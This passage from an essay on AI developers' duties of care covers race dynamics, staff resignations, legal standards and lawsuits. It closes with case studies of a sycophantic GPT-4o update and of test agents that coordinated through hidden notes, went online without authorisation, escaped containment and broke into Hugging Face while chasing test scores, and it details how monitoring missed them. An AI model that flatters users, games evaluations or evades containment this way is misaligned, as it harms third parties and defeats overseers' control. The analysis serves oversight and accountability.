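A smaller increase in risk would cancel a smaller safety advantage. If the careful developer could only get its own risk down to 27 percent, the average would be 29 percent, and raising everyone's risk by about 3.5 percent would cancel the gain. A developer can be more worried than its rivals without being much safer, so Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate for much more capable systems directly challenges the premise. So does an admission by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He thinks the company is doing what it can, but Stanciuc (2026)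 reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he said it still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to solve the problem.

Companies are also poor judges of their own advantage. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because the better they look, the harder it is for Anthropic to defend its own acceleration. He says he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. An outside evaluator with access to several developers could compare their safeguards without the same stake in the answer.

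### The race to the top

In the example, rivals finish first two times in three, so the careful developer can do more good by making them safer than by improving its own methods. If rivals copied enough of its practices to cut their risk from 36 percent back to 30, the average risk would fall from 30 percent to 26. This is the idea behind Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of leading commercially while setting safety practices that rivals are pushed to copy.

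Amodei says the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic's reputation also attracts staff. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

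He admits to "a real tension". The strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for speed considerably, since it means a developer can give up the lead and keep some of its influence. People outside an industry can influence it too, as Frances Kelsey did when she kept thalidomide off the American market as an FDA reviewer.

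Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing on safety and capabilities at once, so its rivals copy some of its safety practices but also hurry towards superintelligence. He likes the recruiting method but sees a flaw in it. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so the company they turned down may get a false idea of what recruits care about.

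The conditions for staying at the front have also changed over time. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. At each stage, the argument for keeping a trustworthy company ahead made it easier to go a little faster. This is one former employee's reading, but it shows how an argument that permits a company to build AI can come to justify leading the field.

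To show that good practices spread this way, one would need to find a rival that adopted a practice soon after Anthropic did, without a law requiring it, and kept it once it became expensive. People at that rival would also have to say that they adopted it because of Anthropic's example. It would help to compare practices that Anthropic promoted with similar ones that only outsiders had asked for.

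The public evidence falls well short of this. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies in his recruiting story. Safety policies are a better example. In September 2023, Anthropic published one that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised them at a second summit in Seoul the following May. Anthropic probably helped by showing what a policy could look like, but nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

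Giving outside evaluators access like an employee's is a more recent practice. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to it unilaterally and that the White House Accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Again the timing fits, though a government was involved.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, the most demanding promise in its policy. Zarkesh counts this commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition, but he also credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency. Both can be true if the practices that spread and last are mostly the ones that don't slow a company down much.

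### What a wiser civilisation would do

Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure", and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. They say that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science all affect how well Anthropic can do right by Claude and by everyone else, but that the company takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

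With that sentence they give up the excuse, but they still justify taking part as a bet that it is better than abstaining. They also acknowledge that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with the company's strategy.

Some of the harm may be to the AI systems. Askell and colleagues are unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If it is, they say, creating it under these conditions could do serious harm from its perspective. They ask what consent Claude can give to experiments on it, or to work that earns Anthropic revenue, and note that it lacks an employee's rights and pay. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases, with rare exceptions, and to interview models before retiring them. It also wants to know if Claude would rather not work for it, but says it would weigh that preference against its commercial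 strategy.

The replaceability argument is weak when applied to harms to Claude itself. If Anthropic had never built Claude, another company's model might have fared worse, but Claude would not have borne these harms. So Anthropic can't tell Claude that the same thing would have happened to it anyway. Anthropic could argue that Claude is better off existing than not, but that is a different defence, and it depends on facts about Claude's welfare that nobody knows.

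Askell and colleagues also apologise, but only for costs to which Anthropic is "contributing unnecessarily". That wording may be too narrow, because people can owe something even for harm they were right to cause. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, but should still pay for the furniture. Even if Anthropic's bet was right, the company could owe something to Claude, if Claude does bear costs, and to any people its models harm.

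Admitting that conditions are bad doesn't by itself lessen Anthropic's blame. Bad conditions can lessen blame when they take away someone's options, but Anthropic chose to enter the race, and it is now part of the competition that OpenAI and Google face. Immature science is an even weaker excuse, because a developer that knows it doesn't understand its models has a reason to slow down. The admission also means that Anthropic can't later claim it didn't know.

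Anyone who makes this argument takes on a duty to support rules that would bind everyone, or at least can't easily deny having one. Imagine a factory owner who says that filtering her waste would bankrupt her because the other factories on the river don't filter theirs. She may have some excuse for polluting this year, but she has no excuse for opposing a law that would make every factory install a filter, because that law would remove the problem she complains of. John Rawls argued in 1971 that everyone has a duty to help bring about just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when this doesn't require too much sacrifice. People who profit from the bad arrangements and have unusual influence over them can reasonably be expected to sacrifice more than most.

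Anthropic has done some of this. Amodei has proposed legislation that would restrict his own company, and Zarkesh says it has delayed its next big training run and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh also thinks its hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation, and doubts the company would find it easy to support a rule that weakened its position. A developer that backs only the limits that suit it is still competing, so Anthropic's response to such a rule would be a good test.

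### Resigning and staying

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought nobody should take this gamble without extraordinary confidence that there was no better course, and asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

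Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but stayed at the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that other key staff who stayed also endorsed the warning.

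Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes colleagues who feel trapped. They believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. This is George's problem, except that many of them do safety work. Benton left to help outsiders see what the companies are doing, because he doubts that governments will restrain an industry whose most advanced work the public can't see.

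A month later Bengio asked everyone who prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies. He grants there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that no company or country is ready to build this technology safely. He admits he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire people who prioritise safety, so he isn't a neutral adviser either.

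His advice seems better for some employees than for others. Losing a researcher who makes models more capable slows the company down a little until it finds a replacement, but losing a safety researcher may make it less safe without slowing it down at all. Suppose a safety researcher finds ten serious faults a year, her post stays empty for six months after she leaves, and her successor then finds eight a year. The company misses six faults in the first year that she would have found, and two in each later year. If she joins an outside evaluator and finds three a year that the company would have overlooked, it takes four years to make up the loss. If Benton is right, AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within the next couple of years, before she has made it up.

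Leaving may have a different effect if many people do it together. A company can easily replace one expert, but perhaps not fifty. Even safety staff could then slow the company down by leaving, provided that managers wouldn't release a model without their work. If managers would release it anyway, a mass departure by the most careful employees could be the worst result. Safety researchers considering Bengio's appeal therefore need to know how much power they have to stop a release.

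People who leave can also affect others, as Glover suggested. Coxon's statement had more than 115 million views within about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after the statement, which grew when heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's statement wasn't the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people. A tenth resignation would probably get much less attention. Hubinger's reply was also influential because he still worked there.

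Joe Carlsmith made the case for joining Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), before he became a lead author of the company's constitution. He supports restraining AI development and considers the danger very serious, but he thought helping to shape Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do. That is a good reason to join if the work affects how models behave and his replacement would do it worse. Williams would add that Carlsmith also has to be able to stand behind the whole enterprise, not only his own part.

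Money makes all these judgements harder to trust. Carlsmith planned to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader commenting online on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his warning more credible, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

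## What developers owe the people they put at risk

A developer can be right to build powerful AI and still owe a great deal to the people it endangers. How much care it owes depends on which of four common standards is applied. Their requirements are mostly similar for easy precautions against large dangers, but differ for burdensome precautions and for irreversible harm.

### Four standards of care

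Under cost-benefit analysis, a developer should take a precaution whenever the expected harm it prevents is larger than its cost, counting gains and losses to everyone. A dollar a bystander loses counts the same as a dollar a customer gains, so a serious harm to a few people can be acceptable if enough others benefit.

Negligence law asks for reasonable care, the care that a sensible person in the same position would take against harm they could foresee. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, turned this into algebra. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

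B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. (If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the drop in probability.) This looks like cost-benefit analysis, but juries rarely see the formula, and a claim for damages needs a victim who can show who caused the harm. A developer that took reasonable care also owes nothing for an accident that happens anyway.

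British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way, the court interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer can skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. No official figure defines "grossly", but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested spending up to three times the value of the harm prevented for workers, and between two and ten times for the public. Some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. For a member of the public, the regulator's usual limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year.

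The precautionary principle deals with harm that may be serious or irreversible. Under the mild version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such harm. A strong version forbids any step with more than a negligible chance of irreversible catastrophe, whatever the step's benefits, and requires the developer to prove that the chance is negligible.

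### One release decision under all four

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 3 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage to other people's businesses. Delaying the release to fix the model's known weaknesses would cost the developer $300 million and lower the chance to 1 percent.

The delay costs $300 million and reduces the expected harm by $400 million, from $600 million to $200 million. Cost-benefit analysis therefore favours it, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's formula. The British standard, with a factor of three, would require the delay even if it cost almost $1.2 billion. The strong precautionary rule adds no further requirement, because money can repair the damage.

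The developer may still refuse to delay. If its assets and insurance would run out after $5 billion, it bears only a quarter of the loss. The delay then costs it $300 million but saves it only $100 million. It would have to bear three-quarters of the loss to break even.

Suppose a further delay would cost $250 million and lower the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing another $100 million in expected harm. Cost-benefit analysis and Hand's formula both favor releasing the model, but the British standard requires the developer to wait because $250 million is less than three times $100 million.

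Cost-benefit analysis and negligence law can also favour different decisions. If the damage were spread over a million businesses, each would lose $20,000, and many would not spend years in court to recover it. The first delay would be just as worthwhile, but the developer would have much less reason to fear a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit can also favour delay when cost-benefit analysis favours release. If the first delay also deprived customers of $150 million in benefits, its total cost would be $450 million, and releasing the model would be the better choice on a cost-benefit basis. A court can count those benefits, but jurors who have just heard from ruined business owners might give them little weight.

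### Harm that is irreversible, or that falls on people who gain nothing

Whether a developer can reverse the harm matters even in cost-benefit analysis. If it could withdraw the model after the first tenth of the damage, the loss would be $2 billion, and the first delay would save only $40 million. Releasing the model and watching closely would then cost less than delaying. If the model's weights might escape, the developer can't count on withdrawing it, so the analysis has to include the full loss. Waiting also has what economists call option value, because the developer can still release the model next month, whereas it can't take back a model it has lost control of.

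If the harm is a permanent loss of control, the $20 billion figure means little. Cost-benefit analysis can justify almost any delay or almost none, depending on how high a price is put on the loss. The strong precautionary rule avoids choosing a price. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, neither delay would be long enough, since even a 0.5 percent chance is 50 times the limit.

| Standard | First delay (costs $300m, saves $400m) | Further delay (costs $250m, saves $100m) | If the harm is irreversible |
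|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Wait | Release | Depends on the price of the loss |
| Reasonable care | Wait | Release | Depends on how a court values the loss |
| British standard, factor of three | Wait | Wait | Wait longer, or never release if the risk is intolerable |
| Strong precaution | No objection to release | No objection to release | Hold until the chance is below 1 in 10,000 |

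A developer could hardly meet the strong rule by pointing to a safe record. Ruling out a 1 percent risk takes a safe record across about 300 comparable models, and the strong rule would require about 30,000. Unless researchers find a better kind of proof, the rule amounts to a ban. It also doesn't settle what to do when waiting could also lead to an irreversible catastrophe, for instance because a more reckless rival would get there first.

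Cost-benefit analysis applies the same test whether or not the victims gain anything from the model. The other standards take this into account to some extent. British regulators tolerate ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, partly because workers are paid for a job they know to be dangerous. In negligence law, a customer, unlike a bystander, may have signed away the right to sue.

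If the developer skips the further delay, it keeps $250 million, and strangers bear $100 million more in expected harm. As with the gains from automation, the $250 million is more than enough to compensate the people harmed. But compensation is not enough when the danger is death, and the people in danger would refuse the payment if asked.

### Häggström's argument from consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks a passenger, travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger says no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. A new model can do much more good than saving five minutes, but it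 puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman also did not ask the people he would put at risk.

Häggström accepts some risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure was 2 percent. Häggström doesn't give his, but he thinks the actual risk is well into double digits. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

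Häggström then asks who may accept such a risk on everyone else's behalf. In medicine, a doctor needs each patient's informed consent. If a developer needed the same from everyone it might harm, any one of them could veto the project, and Häggström accepts that this would halt technological progress. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

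This answers the objection that consent would forbid almost everything, but it complicates the argument. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, would not call a majority vote informed consent, because the people who lose the vote can't opt out. If 60 percent of humanity voted to accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, the other 40 percent would face the same risk. A vote gives the decision some legitimacy and lets the public demand information and conditions, but the people who voted against the risk still haven't consented to it.

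Hansson has suggested another test for everyday risks, which is whether the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads, and traffic rules protect everyone. By this test, a developer doesn't need a world vote before releasing a model that might cause repairable damage, as long as the benefits are widely shared and the developer compensates the victims. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone is much harder to defend. It is 100 times the yearly risk of death that British regulators allow for a member of the public, and many of the people exposed to it may never share in the gains.

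Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as someone dying of cancer who has to wait for a cure. Häggström criticises Bostrom's calculations for ignoring consent but doesn't say how the dying should give theirs. However, a company that doesn't build superintelligence leaves the patient as ill as before, as does every other company that doesn't build it, while one that causes a catastrophe takes away lives that people already had. This difference does less to defend a government that bans the technology, because the ban stops other people from trying to save the patient, so the government owes the patient a justification too.

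The numbers matter as well. About 62 million people die each year, and a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction prevents 80 million expected deaths. So even if AI could end all death, a year's delay that achieved this reduction would save more people than it cost. If it reduced the risk by only half a point, it would cost more than it saved. (This counts deaths, not years of life.)

A reader commenting on Häggström's blog pointed out that people have made most decisions in history without consent or a vote, and doubted that a referendum would go the way Häggström expects. The reader would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for a 99 percent chance of good lives lasting 1,000 years. Past practice is a poor justification, since people made many of those decisions badly. But the uncertainty about how the public would vote is a good reason to ask them.

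The argument from consent is strongest against one company deciding for everyone that a serious chance of catastrophe is worth taking. It is less useful for deciding how fast an elected government should let the industry move. Nobody can hold a world election on AI, so requiring one before further development would in effect mean an indefinite halt. A developer could still take steps such as publishing its own estimate of the danger and agreeing in advance to obey a legislature that refuses the risk.

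### Whether competition or expense lowers the duty

Häggström lists several reasons why companies keep going despite knowing the danger, including market incentives, the belief that somebody else would do it, and confidence that they can handle the problem. He adds that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. The law has mostly taken the same view. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios, which few tug owners supplied then. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

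Expense affects what a developer owes, because three of the four standards weigh the cost of a precaution. But Britain's safety regulator doesn't consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution when it judges what is reasonably practicable, and American negligence law generally doesn't lower the standard for a poor defendant. An airline that can't afford to maintain its aircraft shouldn't fly them. Likewise, a developer that can't afford a sealed environment for testing a dangerous model shouldn't run the test.

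Money lost to competitors is also a weaker excuse than it looks. Suppose $200 million of the $300 million cost of the first delay is profit that moves to a rival with an equally good product. The rival gains that $200 million, so the delay costs society only $100 million. Cost-benefit analysis should therefore give lost market share less weight than the company does.

Competition matters more when it changes how much harm a delay prevents. If half the danger moves to the rival along with the customers, the first delay saves $200 million instead of $400 million, which is still more than the $100 million it costs society. If all the danger moves, the delay prevents nothing, and cost-benefit analysis no longer supports it. Negligence law is stricter. American courts have held that someone whose careless fire merges with another and burns down a house can be liable even if the other fire would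 have destroyed the house on its own.

A rival's behaviour can change how much good a precaution does, but it doesn't justify carelessness. A developer that cites competition as a reason to skip precautions should be able to say which ones its rivals have made useless. That is hard to do for precautions in internal testing, because a developer can contain its own agents whatever its rivals do.

### Making the developer bear the loss

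Liability can give a developer a selfish reason to take care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the release example, a developer liable for the full harm could expect to pay $600 million if it released the model at once. Waiting would cost it $500 million, with $300 million for the delay and $200 million for the remaining risk. Negligence law gives it a stronger reason to wait, provided courts recognise the delay as reasonable care. It would then owe nothing for the remaining risk, so waiting would cost $300 million, compared with an expected $600 million for releasing at once.

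Both incentives weaken when victims can't recover their full losses. The developer in the example waits under negligence law only if victims recover more than half of their losses, and under strict liability only if they recover more than three-quarters. If victims recover a quarter, releasing immediately costs the developer an expected $150 million in damages, so it will release under either rule.

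Strict liability spares courts from having to work out which precautions were reasonable, a question the developer can usually answer much better. It also gives a developer a reason to ask whether it should run a dangerous test at all. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts should use the rules for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, because nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure. Hawthorne similarly asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from AI agents. One obstacle is that the rules for ultrahazardous activities mostly cover injury and physical damage, while a hacked company may lose only data and business.

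Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who should pay. Insurance could make more money available to victims, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to insist on precautions. But insurers have been pulling back from AI, as Allen (2026) writes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

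*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up a mutual insurer with their own money. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. If five developers each put in $5 billion, the fund could cover the $20 billion loss in the example, and each developer would have a financial reason to worry about the other four. The insurer would be judging its own members, so it would need inspectors who don't depend on them.

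No fund could pay for the worst outcomes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a break-in does $10 million of damage, and the same fault had a 1 in 100 chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The court would add about $200 million. This would make a developer pay for extreme risks while it still has the money, but a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute.

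### California against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation. The complaint argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

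In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and, since the break-in, has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

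Bonta's case resembles a claim that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, but he sued under two other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state can use these laws to seek changes before a larger harm occurs.

*The T.J. Hooper* suggests that pointing to other labs with the same problem is a weak defence. But if none of them knew how to contain such agents, that would help OpenAI show that it couldn't reasonably have prevented the attack. The better-sealed environment it built afterwards doesn't prove that it should have had one in July. California generally bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence or other fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Bonta would need to show what OpenAI knew, and could have done, before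 the attack.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to follow court orders about how it operates, and either could affect the company much more than a small penalty.

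### The suit to stop five developers

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: building AI that improves itself, building AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outside computers, or can escape their developers' control.

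In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits allege that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. If that is true, reasonable care during development would not be enough, so this suit is closer to the strong precautionary rule than California's is. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

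Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But they don't show that a particular product will cause it, and "really, really badly" covers more than extinction. If candour mainly helps plaintiffs, companies have a reason to say less about risk. Requiring every developer to report its incidents and risk estimates would reduce that temptation.

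Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a 2023 health insurance case. Even so, a judge may hesitate to use a law about business practices to halt an entire field of research, and may think the decision belongs to a legislature.

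Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it wants rules for the whole industry instead of just one company. An order against one developer could send its customers to rivals that are no safer. The nonprofits' suit partly avoids this problem by naming five companies, but a California court couldn't easily bind developers in China.

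Companies can also be sued for slowing down together. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Each company can still delay its models on its own, but a joint delay may need government approval to be safe from such suits.

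## What haste and care have cost AI developers since 2025

Courts may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already published a good deal about what they knew and when, both in cases where they went ahead too soon and in others where they chose to wait. These accounts give some idea of whether more care would have helped and what the companies would have given up by taking it.

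### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

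OpenAI had several reasons to be careful with its update to GPT-4o. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against those results. It launched the update based on the users' response.

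The user trial could hardly have caught this fault. Among other changes, the update began rewarding the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, and the trial also judged the model partly by those ratings. A model trained to win users' approval will usually do well when tested on it. Trying a model on a small group first is a good way to find faults before they affect many people, but only if developers measure the right thing.

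Users would have lost very little if OpenAI had delayed the update to write a new test. The old version worked, and they would have gone without only a few improvements, such as fresher data, which they lost anyway when the company withdrew the update. The harm from releasing it is much harder to count. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had used the new version and it had led one in 100,000 to make a rash decision, that would be 5,000 people, but nobody could tell them apart from everyone else who did something rash that week.

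This harm was preventable, whatever its size. OpenAI knew about the danger and could have tested for it at little expense. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over a model's bad behaviour even when user figures looked good.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models when some of its agents, which were supposed to be working alone and offline, found a way to leave one another notes in shared software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to May 12 and the first unauthorised internet access to May 26. One of the company's teams noticed both behaviours in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about the notes, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention that alarm, but a longer technical report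 does, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The people repairing the software didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back online, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

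The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, Axios reported. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside OpenAI. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei pointed out. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Many already had the right answer but kept attacking, without any gain, because they believed it wasn't enough.

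OpenAI already had the precaution most likely to have prevented this, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That finding is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had expanded and improved its monitoring after the incident. Even so, monitoring this one set of tests would have taken a fifth more computing power, which is little compared with the weeks of research that OpenAI later gave up.

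An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on June 27. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. After the most serious kind of alarm, the staff on call should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This directly addresses the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, in which the people urging caution end up having to prove there is danger. The rule also costs money, since many alarms will be false. If each pause costs $100,000 and one alarm in 200 is real, the company spends $20 million on pauses for every real alarm. The rule is worth having if the average breach it prevents would cost more than that.

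OpenAI found that the instructions and software its ChatGPT customers get can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. But it had run the test with weaker safeguards to find out what its models could do, and restoring all of the safeguards might have hidden some of the models' abilities.

Impossible tasks also contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck would have taken fairly little effort, and OpenAI is now training its models this way, but it would have been hard to know beforehand how much this mattered.

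The agents escaped through software flaws that were unknown at the time, so nobody could have repaired every hole in advance. The way they worked together also surprised specialists, as one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot. But OpenAI could have prevented the break-in without predicting any of this, by noticing that agents were online when they shouldn't have been and stopping them. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also describes the episode as a failure of containment, in which security principles three decades old still decided the outcome.

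### The wrong connection in Anthropic's tests

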